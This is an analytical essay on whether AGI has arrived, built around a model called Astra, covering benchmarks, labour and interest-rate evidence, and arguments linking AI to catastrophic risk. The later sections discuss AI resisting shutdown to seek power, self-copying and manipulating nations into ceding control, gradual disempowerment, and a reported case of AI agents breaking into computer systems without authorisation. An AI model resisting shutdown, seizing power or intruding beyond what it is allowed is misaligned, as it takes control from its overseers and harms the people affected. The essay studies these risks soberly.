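Brockman's claim is vaguer but easier to defend. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at a press briefing for Astra's release but called AGI itself a "gray, fuzzy thing". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI. He now thinks the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one will cross most people's threshold for AGI. A survey could check this. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought such agreement unlikely by 2039, even within their own panel, but they answered before Astra came out.

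Others at OpenAI were more guarded. Sam Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the release, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks on an ordinary computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. For some older tests, including Turing's imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. In 2025, people who talked for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and another person took the model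 for the human 73 per cent of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*. Turing had predicted only that interrogators would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. Success in conversation was a poor guide to other abilities, since leading models of that period often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

The society also considered a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra helped to verify it. An achievement shared between two systems doesn't show that either one is AGI. If the proof survives independent checking, though, it would count towards Karnofsky's PASTA, which can consist of several systems.

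Several months before Astra's release, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields are philosophy, computer science and linguistics, made a more careful case for AGI in *Nature*. They argued that existing systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they attribute disagreement to unfair comparisons and a bias towards human ways of thinking. Johnson, writing for the University of California, presents the commentary as an answer to the question Turing raised in 1950.

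One objection is that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes and judge both by their output. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, but engineers built language models and know that they basically work by predicting the next piece of text. This gives a reason to doubt that good results on familiar tasks will carry over to unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't refute a claim about ability, since a machine that does an accountant's job has done it however it works. A researcher commenting on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), who was less optimistic about human-level AI than Chen and colleagues, thought it more useful to ask whether models represent the world systematically and use those representations to generate their answers. The researcher cited evidence on both sides.

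Chen and colleagues' conclusion is close to what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 about much weaker models. Even if it is right, someone could still doubt that a generally intelligent system could do most jobs.

### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues tried to settle such arguments with a score. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together across people. The score gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, and 100 per cent means AGI.

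| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of invented words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
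| Storing long-term memories | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil, or answer without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and can reword the questions to check whether a model has memorised the answers. This makes the score harder to manipulate, but two graders may reach different totals.

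The total is also hard to interpret. A third of the 30-point gain between the two models came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. If the score kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 100 per cent in about 2029, but three of the ten abilities had not improved at all. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system unable to store new memories could score 90 per cent and still be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting the scores for all ten abilities. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores are a year behind the best systems.

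Whether the zero for memory matters depends on what counts as part of the machine. A model can compensate for its lack of memory by taking in a very long text at once or by searching stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system keeps memories inside the model or in a scratchpad, and told Stratechery that scratchpads had worked far better than anyone had reason to expect.

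Brockman seems right in principle about the ability threshold, because an employer who hires a forgetful bookkeeper with excellent notes cares only whether the accounts are correct. But notes are a weaker substitute for skills that people learn by practice, such as knowing which of a client's explanations to distrust. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* lists continual learning and vision among the hardest remaining problems.

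The score devised by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't cover a good deal of human work. They started from a list of 16 abilities and excluded six physical or sensory ones, such as touch, smell and the control of movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). They also left out specialised knowledge that has economic value, so a system could score 100 per cent without being able to audit a company. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition excludes autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person's prompts. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and they use a separate name, "Replacement AI", for machines that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones.

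### Unfamiliar games

The organisation ARC Prize uses ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI systems can learn something new. It puts them in unfamiliar game-like environments without written instructions, where they have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one setting and 99.9 per cent in another.

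The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's standard harness is designed to work with any company's model, while the other harness let Astra keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The lower score, from the standard harness, is better for comparing Astra with its competitors, but the higher score is a better guide to what people can build with it. The 37-point gap also supports both sides of the argument about memory, because Astra depends heavily on the software around it but can do nearly everything the test requires with the right software.

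Even 62.7 per cent is a large improvement, and ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. According to Forrester, the model wrote its own software tools while playing but did not retain what it learned after the run. That is a serious limitation for jobs in which a new employee would improve over several months.

The test also leaves out dealing with other people, handling physical objects and using expert knowledge. ARC Prize cautions that mastering it isn't proof of AGI. Forrester nevertheless declared that AGI had arrived, using its own 2025 definition, which covers learning, collaboration and making tools. Forrester called Astra "just barely competent" and judged collaboration to be its weakest point.

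Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed a much harder test of ten tasks, such as writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and mastering a new video game within hours. They would regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks sound more like tests of superintelligence. This seems fair, because very few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay.

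### Paid projects and long tasks

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the employment test. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in 2025, using projects for which clients had paid freelancers, and checked whether an AI system's finished work was good enough for a client to accept. In the first results, that October, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. That figure predates Astra and is little evidence of what Astra can do, but it shows how far a system that did well on exams could be from doing paid work. A client who orders an animated advert needs usable files in the right format, and a good plan is almost no use without them. The index covers only work that freelancers can deliver remotely, so it leaves out nursing and building, as well as most of what salaried staff do with their colleagues.

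The length of the tasks METR finds a model can complete depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's limit was at least 16 hours at 50 per cent reliability, but 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 per cent. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

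The length of task a system can complete depends heavily on how reliable it must be. Suppose a system succeeds at 16-hour tasks half of the time, and has the same chance in every hour of work of making a mistake that makes the task fail. Its success rate on a task of t hours is then 0.5^(t/16), so it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR's actual figure for 80 per cent success is lower than this simple model predicts.

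Which of these figures matters depends on how much trouble a failure causes. If a programmer can test a piece of code in a minute, a system that fails half the time is still very useful, because she can run it again. An auditor can't do this so easily, since checking the accounts properly may take almost as long as preparing them. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and their results are fairly easy to score. They leave out physical work and jobs whose results are hard to judge, such as managing a team or teaching a child.

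AI systems are getting faster as well as more accurate. An article on the Israeli news site ynet, *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 65.7 per cent. But models can also need supervision. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours, so it did not do the task unaided and saved hardly any labour.

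### Software, firms and young workers

If AI were already changing the economy, software would be one of the most likely places to see it. A study by He and colleagues finds that developers now complete about twice as many merged code changes (changes that a project has accepted) as before. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. They found no corresponding rise in downloads.

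A bottleneck could explain why AI increases coding more than releases. Suppose that writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed to release a program, and that design, testing and approval take the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77 per cent, of the original time. Developers can then release 30 per cent more programs. Even instant coding would allow only 56 per cent more, because 1/0.64 is about 1.56. These shares are invented to fit the result, and the 2.8 figure, an increase of 180 per cent, is the top of the range. Some of the extra code may also be unnecessary.

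The lack of extra downloads suggests that people's time is another limit. They can use only so much software, so a larger supply of programs doesn't necessarily make them better off. Download counts would leave out some benefits, however, such as those from a small tool that one company writes for its own staff.

Adoption is growing steadily in the rest of the economy. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18 per cent of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026. If the share kept growing by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. The share doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. A restaurant that writes its menu with a chatbot may count the same as an insurance company that processes its claims with AI.

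Employment data show a possible effect of AI on young workers. In an August 2026 update to their study of AI and jobs, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They find no widespread displacement of workers. AI could plausibly affect the young first, because employers can stop hiring junior staff without dismissing anyone, and because junior staff do many of the well-defined tasks that AI does best. But technology companies also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, and a comparison between occupations can't fully separate the effect of those cuts from the effect of AI.

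This resembles the case of the handloom weavers more than a general transition. One group can suffer large losses while total employment changes little, and those losses are still serious for the people affected.

### What interest rates suggest

Financial markets offer evidence about the future because investors lose money if they ignore a coming change, but share prices are hard to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's announcement, Nvidia fell by 2 per cent, while CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI's business, rose by 15 per cent. Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things at once. For example, competition could keep AI companies' profits low even if their products transformed the economy.

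Halperin prefers to judge whether investors expect AI to raise growth by looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies that expect rapid growth want to borrow more, so lenders can demand a higher return. Halperin's rule of thumb is that an extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, real rates should rise by about eight points.

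Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, but that starting point is misleading. Rates were unusually low during the pandemic, and central banks then raised interest rates to bring down inflation. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors expect growth to increase by the same amount, as the rule would imply if taken literally. Halperin attributes only some of the rise to AI, through technology companies' borrowing and spending on data centres, and Astra's release added little.

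Looking at the days around new releases avoids some of this problem. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin takes this to suggest that the models disappointed investors. But ordinary bond yields include expected inflation, so they would also fall if investors thought AI would make goods cheaper. Investors can also be disappointed by a very good model if they expected an even better one.

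Markets give little sign that investors expect explosive growth soon. Halperin helped run a survey of several groups, from the public to AI researchers. Most respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to GDP growth. His own forecast for the next five years is a boom twice as fast and twice as strong as the dot-com boom. Investors may be wrong, especially about a technology with no close precedent, but they have more at stake than survey respondents do.

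### Present systems against two yardsticks

Present systems can be compared fairly concretely with Karnofsky's condition on jobs, especially the version that requires AI to do, at roughly human cost, work worth more than half of the world's wages. No test measures this directly, but present systems very probably fall short. Much of the world's paid work is physical, including farming, construction, driving, cooking and caring for people, and the tests on which Astra does best include none of it.

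Suppose jobs done at a computer accounted for 60 per cent of the world's wages, which is probably generous. To reach half of all wages, AI would have to do five-sixths of that work by value. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on the short tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Even if it did as well on whole jobs, it would cover only about 44 per cent of world wages (0.726 × 60). The real figure is likely to be much lower, because a job involves many tasks in sequence and somebody has to notice the failures. At an 80 per cent success rate per task, an AI would complete a sequence of five tasks without a failure only about a third of the time.

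AI may not be very far from the threshold, because it could get there through office work alone. Under the same assumption, a system that succeeded at 95 per cent of computer-based work would cover 57 per cent of wages without doing any physical work. The threshold would be much harder to reach if computer-based jobs earned less than half of the world's wages, since improvement in office work alone would not be enough.

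Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's definition requires total factor productivity to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average. If that average is about 1 per cent a year in the United States, productivity would have to grow by at least 3 to 5 per cent a year. With another two percentage points from additional labour and capital, GDP would grow by 5 to 7 per cent a year. Altman and Amodei have talked about growth of this size, but Halperin sees no sign of it yet. If AI added half a percentage point to annual GDP growth, as most people in his survey expect, and all of it came from higher productivity, productivity would grow only 1.5 times as fast as its old average.

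Investment in AI could make GDP a misleading guide here. Roytburg reports that the largest technology companies' annual capital spending is about 2 per cent of US GDP. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for the centre. A construction boom could therefore speed up GDP growth without speeding up growth in total factor productivity.

Present systems thus meet some definitions based on ability, such as Emerging AGI, but fall well short of both of these standards. These results are compatible, because Astra could solve nearly every game in ARC-AGI-3 without changing what most of the world's workers do.

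### Why the economic data would show a transition late

Like steam and electricity, AI can take time to raise productivity even after it works well. Firms have to find out which tasks a system does reliably, change their procedures and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. A hospital, for example, has to run trials and train its staff before it can rely on AI diagnoses.

The effects of AI take even longer to appear in national statistics, which average a few fast-changing industries with many slow ones. If an industry that makes up 2 per cent of the economy becomes 30 per cent more productive over three years, it adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. Statistical agencies also revise their figures for years, and their early estimates may count the staff time spent reorganising a business as a cost but miss the value of the result.

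An effect this small would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose productivity growth typically strays by 1 percentage point from its average in any one year. The typical error in an average over n years is then 1/√n points. If an effect has to be twice as large as that error before economists can be fairly confident of it, detecting an increase of d points takes about (2/d)^2 years:

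| Increase in annual productivity growth | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 100 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 1 point | 4 |
| 2 points | 1 |

A productivity surge large enough to meet the economists' target would therefore be visible soon after it began, but the gradual build-up to it would be much harder to see. If AI added 0.1 points to growth this year and its contribution doubled every year, it would add 0.8 points in the fourth year and 3.2 points in the sixth. Someone looking at the national figures in the fourth year could reasonably conclude that AI was having very little effect.

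These figures would look much the same if AI's contribution were going to level off at 0.8 points. More detailed data could help tell the two cases apart. If the bottlenecks in software are disappearing, releases and useful products should begin to catch up with the growth in code. If AI is spreading to harder work, similar gains should appear in industries where people can't check a result by running a program.

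## Arguments that link the thresholds to catastrophic risk

National statistics may show a transition only years after it begins, which would be a serious problem if AI could do irreversible harm in the meantime. People who worry about this therefore have to reason from what machines might be able to do. Most of their arguments start from the ability threshold, because a machine that can do a person's work might also design better machines or make the person unnecessary. A different argument starts from the impact threshold and concludes that AI deserves more attention than most other causes. The harm is usually an existential catastrophe, which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so could a permanent loss of control over the future.

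### Machines that design better machines

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote a 1951 text in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument has four premises:

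1. Machines will become able to do AI research as well as the people who do it now.
2. They will then produce successors that are even better at AI research.
3. The cycle will continue until AI is far more capable than people, too quickly for companies or governments to respond.
4. Some of the resulting systems will pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and people will be unable to stop them.

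The first premise requires less than human-level AI, since a system could invent better algorithms without being able to repair a roof or comfort a patient.

A machine exactly as good as one researcher adds no more to a laboratory than one new recruit would, so human-level AI makes a large difference to research only if a company can run many copies cheaply. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers and can afford the chips to run 50,000 machine researchers. Its research staff would grow about 50-fold. If each machine cost a thousand times as much to run, the same budget would pay for only 50 of them, and the staff would grow by 5 per cent. Even the larger staff would need chips for its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback from better AI to faster research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

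Disagreement about the speed of the cycle is partly about which period to measure. Bostrom measured the "takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson considered an earlier period more important, when AI already has a huge impact but is still below human level. AI that could do four-fifths of research tasks would speed up work on automating the rest, so very rapid change might begin before anyone had built a human-level system.

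The fourth premise needs its own support, because fast progress alone is not a catastrophe. Carlsmith takes it seriously because power helps with almost any objective. A system that planned well enough would notice that it could achieve more with extra computing power, and little or nothing if switched off. It might therefore try to stop people from switching it off, whereas a damaged nuclear reactor is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

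Some writers compare people facing more intelligent AI to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence on how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

### People whose work nobody needs

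*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power even if no AI seizes it. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. People influence them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but the need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers may matter even more. If AI did the work instead, both kinds of influence would weaken. Institutions would then drift away from what people want, and each one that drifted would make the others harder to correct. Eventually, people may be unable to influence important decisions or even to secure food and shelter.

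Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. Someone who loses her wages also loses most of her influence as a customer. A firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't. Some of the effects could begin before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to take over translation has little reason to spend five years learning Japanese, and if enough students think this way, their country will come to depend on AI for translation.

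Governments depend on people in similar ways. States that rely on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens tend to be less responsive to them, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be too. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated weapons would remove that check.

Taxing the profits from AI to pay everyone an income could keep people out of poverty, but it would leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think this remedy would move the problem from the economy to politics.

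How much leverage people lose depends on which tasks machines can do, and at what price. If AI did all office work but no physical work, nurses, builders and soldiers could still go on strike. The argument that people would lose their leverage is much stronger for HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, because those machines do everything more cheaply than people. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow during the early stages of automation and collapse before machines can do the last tasks, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

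Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People also organise and resist, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of mass unemployment could lead to strikes, bans or new political parties long before machines had taken most jobs. He doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because the conflict could be more disruptive than the technology.

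Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and that states could use AI to predict and suppress protests. Jedlička seems right that a slide into powerlessness is not inevitable. American campaigners have already stopped some data centres, for example. But a strike works only while employers still need the strikers, so resistance is more likely to succeed early. Waiting is therefore still unsafe even though the objection makes the outcome less certain, especially as Kulveit and colleagues believe no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing such a slide.

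### A deadline for safety research

If human-level AI would be dangerous, researchers need to know how to make it safe before it arrives, so a forecast of its arrival is also an estimate of their deadline. Suppose the necessary research starts in 2026 and takes 15 years. It would finish in 2041, one year before the date by which AI Impacts' respondents give even odds of HLMI and 57 years before the equivalent date for full automation of labour, but nine years after Metaculus forecasters expect the "first general AI system". Whether the research would finish in time therefore depends on the definition and the forecasters.

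An even-odds date is also a poor deadline, because it leaves a 50 per cent chance of being late. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Someone who relied on their forecast and would accept only that much risk of being late would have to finish by 2039, two years before the even-odds date.

The arrival of human-level AI may not be the right event to plan for. In a December 2020 post, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that planners should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. This could come when a company deploys a dangerous system, when it finishes training one, or years earlier because of less advanced AI.

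The premise with the least support is that the research will take a long time. Nobody knows whether the problem needs five years of work or 50, or how much of the work can start before the relevant machines exist. Carlsmith notes that his main arguments don't require dangerous AI to arrive by any particular date. If it is far away, though, researchers can learn less about it from present systems, and some early work may address the wrong kind of machine.

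### Ranking causes by importance

Karnofsky ranked causes partly by how many people they would affect and how deeply. His organisation was willing to support work that was unlikely to succeed if success would have a large enough effect, so even a modest chance of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution mattered to him.

In May 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent. He wrote that without this view, the cause would probably still have received some attention, but not such high priority.

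Karnofsky based the estimate mainly on long discussions with three friends who were also his technical advisers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other researchers had been listing the main unsolved problems in AI. The list was not obviously long, and none of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky admitted that his advisers were not a representative sample and that his post was unlikely to convince outsiders. But he said he had not chosen the figure just to avoid sounding overconfident, since his investigation could have led him to a lower one. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5 per cent chance of competing with ordinary meat in the same period.

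The difference between a 10 per cent and a 1 per cent probability can change which use of money is expected to save more lives. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and could spend it on a health programme that saves one life for every $5,000, or 20,000 lives in total. It could instead fund AI safety. It estimates a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI, a 10 per cent chance that such AI would kill everyone, and a one in a thousand chance that its money would prevent this catastrophe. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 8 billion, or 80,000. If either of the 10 per cent estimates were 1 per cent instead, the expected number would be 8,000, fewer than the health programme would save.

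| Assumptions | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 80,000 | $1,250 |
| Chance of transformative AI is 1% | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| Money prevents one catastrophe in 10,000 | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| Both of these changes | 800 | $125,000 |
| Both changes, but counting 800 billion present and future people | 80,000 | $1,250 |

At 10 per cent, AI safety saves four times as many lives as the health programme, but at 1 per cent it saves fewer than half as many. The conclusion is just as sensitive to the estimate of how much good the money would do, which is usually harder to defend. The conclusion also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it killed 15 per cent of people, the loss at which Muehlhauser would begin to worry about a collapse, the first figure in the table would fall to 12,000.

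Karnofsky's 10 per cent estimate supports only one of these assumptions. He was estimating the chance of a very large change, which could be good or bad, and he left the risks for a later post. The size of the change is a good reason to study AI carefully. Claiming that safety research is the best use of money also requires evidence that the change could go badly wrong and that the research would help.

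### Whether the outcome would last

AI safety looks worthwhile again in the last row of the table because that row includes people who don't exist yet. Extinction would affect them, but a catastrophe that people survived would affect them as much only if its results lasted. Arguments about the long-run future therefore often rely on lock-in, in which the course of a society has become extremely hard to change.

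The argument is that a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution would give some people or machines the power to reshape institutions. If nothing could later remove them, their values might guide civilisation for a very long time. What people do before the transition could then matter more than almost anything they do afterwards.

The size of the transition is not enough to support this conclusion. Industrialisation permanently raised what people could produce, but it didn't preserve the institutions of 1850. Over the next century or so, slavery became illegal in most countries, many women gained the vote and the European empires broke up. Kokotajlo thinks it was fairly clear by 1700 that European powers would dominate the world, but their dominance did not give them permanent rule over their colonies.

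The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that the usual sources of political change would stop working. Political systems often change when a ruler dies, when soldiers refuse orders or when officials leak information. Turing remarked in 1951 that there would be no question of machines dying. An automated army might never disobey, and a government that could predict every protest might survive mistakes that would have brought down any earlier regime.

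These are good reasons to think that lock-in is possible, but they don't show that it is likely. A regime would also have to survive foreign rivals, technical failures and disputes among its own leaders, and keep control of its machines. The argument for acting now also depends on people being able to tell which actions would improve the outcome. For instance, a treaty that gave one authority control of AI might prevent a war or create the permanent regime that its supporters feared.

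### Dangerous abilities below human level

Many of these arguments use human-level AI as a rough marker for when AI becomes dangerous. It may be the wrong marker, because a machine can defeat people without matching all their abilities. Early champion chess programs probably had worse judgement than the best human players, but won because they could examine far more positions. In a struggle for power, an AI might make up for poor social judgement by working quickly and copying itself.

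Critch and Krueger therefore define danger without referring to human level. They call AI "prepotent" if deploying it would change the world at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. Prepotent AI is transformative AI that people can't stop. They describe three abilities that might each be enough:

- doing science and engineering better than all the world's experts together
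- copying itself and using up resources faster than people could respond
- persuading or manipulating whole nations into giving up control of their resources

A virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent than the animal, because it only has to overcome one specific obstacle, the immune system.

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI would be very dangerous by default, though it would not necessarily kill anyone. People can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures and need suitable air, water and food, whereas machines can already work on Mars. A large change that nobody could stop might eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, even if no one intended it to.

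The condition that people couldn't stop the change "even if they all agreed" excludes some dangers that people could stop but might not. In the early stages of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could probably still reverse course if everyone wanted to, but firms and states would have strong reasons not to. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that humanity could die out even though it could have saved itself at every step, but they concentrate on cases in which it can't.

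To meet Carlsmith's test, an AI system must outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It must also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those plans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but fails the last condition because it has no model of anything beyond the board.

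He estimated a 65 per cent chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. Five more conditions would have to hold for an existential catastrophe by then: people have strong incentives to build the systems; safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; some of the systems seek power in harmful ways; they permanently disempower nearly everyone; and this disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the chance of all six conditions holding at about 5 per cent, which implies about 8 per cent if the systems are possible and affordable (0.05 / 0.65). A year later he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

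A defender of the human-level threshold can reply that it covers dangers nobody has thought to list. The abilities that bring power also change with technology, and a talent for hacking would have been useless in 1900. Carlsmith doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. When he wants a precise standard, he prefers one close to HLMI, although he thinks weaker systems could be dangerous too.

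It seems best to use both thresholds for specific abilities and a threshold for human-level AI. Thresholds for specific abilities, which some AI companies already use in their safety policies, can provide an early warning. A system that matched people at every task would need close attention even if tests had found no specific dangerous ability.

In mid-2026, AI agents broke into computer systems without authorisation, although there was no agreement that AGI existed. AI can therefore do unauthorised harm before people agree that it is AGI, so a safety plan that starts only after they agree would start too late. The intrusions don't show that the agents could have taken lasting control of anything important. They also don't show that the agents were below human level on every definition, since people disagreed about the definitions too.

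### Losing control before the economy speeds up

Economic growth could be an equally poor warning. Kokotajlo points out that faster growth and a loss of control would both be effects of better AI, but they might depend on different abilities and take different lengths of time, so it would be a coincidence if they arrived together.

In one of his examples, a government and a technology company build a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price it can replace very few workers, but a single copy might be enough to advise a political faction or to persuade officials that the safeguards on it were adequate. People could lose control while GDP was still growing at its usual rate.

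Changing an economy also takes longer than winning some political struggles. Companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which useful robots exist for several years before there are enough of them to affect GDP. By then AI research has sped up so much that growth jumps from 3 to 300 per cent a year without a period at 30 per cent.

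Cotra's definition of transformative AI avoids part of this problem, because software can qualify before people have adopted it widely. But the $10,000-an-hour system would still not qualify, because it would be profitable in so few places. Karnofsky's rough definition would include it if the loss of control led to a large enough transition. But Carlsmith notes that the transition would then be the result forecasters were trying to predict, not its cause.

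Kokotajlo also argues from history that European powers controlled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but the growth of world output did not really pick up until around 1850. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that world population growth had already increased by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that figures for the leading countries would be a better guide than world GDP, but thought most of his argument still held. De Long's unadjusted estimates support the objection, since total output grew almost four times as fast between 1500 and 1800 as in the previous five centuries.

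The example is weaker than it appears, but growth of 0.37 per cent a year would hardly have warned anyone in Mexico. Kokotajlo advises against relying on such comparisons, and he accepts that control might be lost only after growth had sped up. His argument shows that ordinary GDP figures are not evidence of safety, but it does not show that control will be lost before growth speeds up. He would pay more attention to whether smaller failures warn people, how many projects are at the frontier and how seriously people take the risk.

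### Services instead of a single agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes self-improving AI as a collection of services, called comprehensive AI services, rather than the single machine with its own goals that people often imagine. Companies create AI through research and development and use it to perform tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually automate them and speed up its own improvement. In time there might be a service for every task, including the creation of new services.

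Together these services would have the abilities of a general intelligence, but no single system would need all of them. One might translate contracts, another design chips and a third check the designs. Drexler said at EA Global in 2018 that agents would be useful products in such an economy rather than the centre of it. On this view, the world could reach human-level AI without creating any system that might try to take over.

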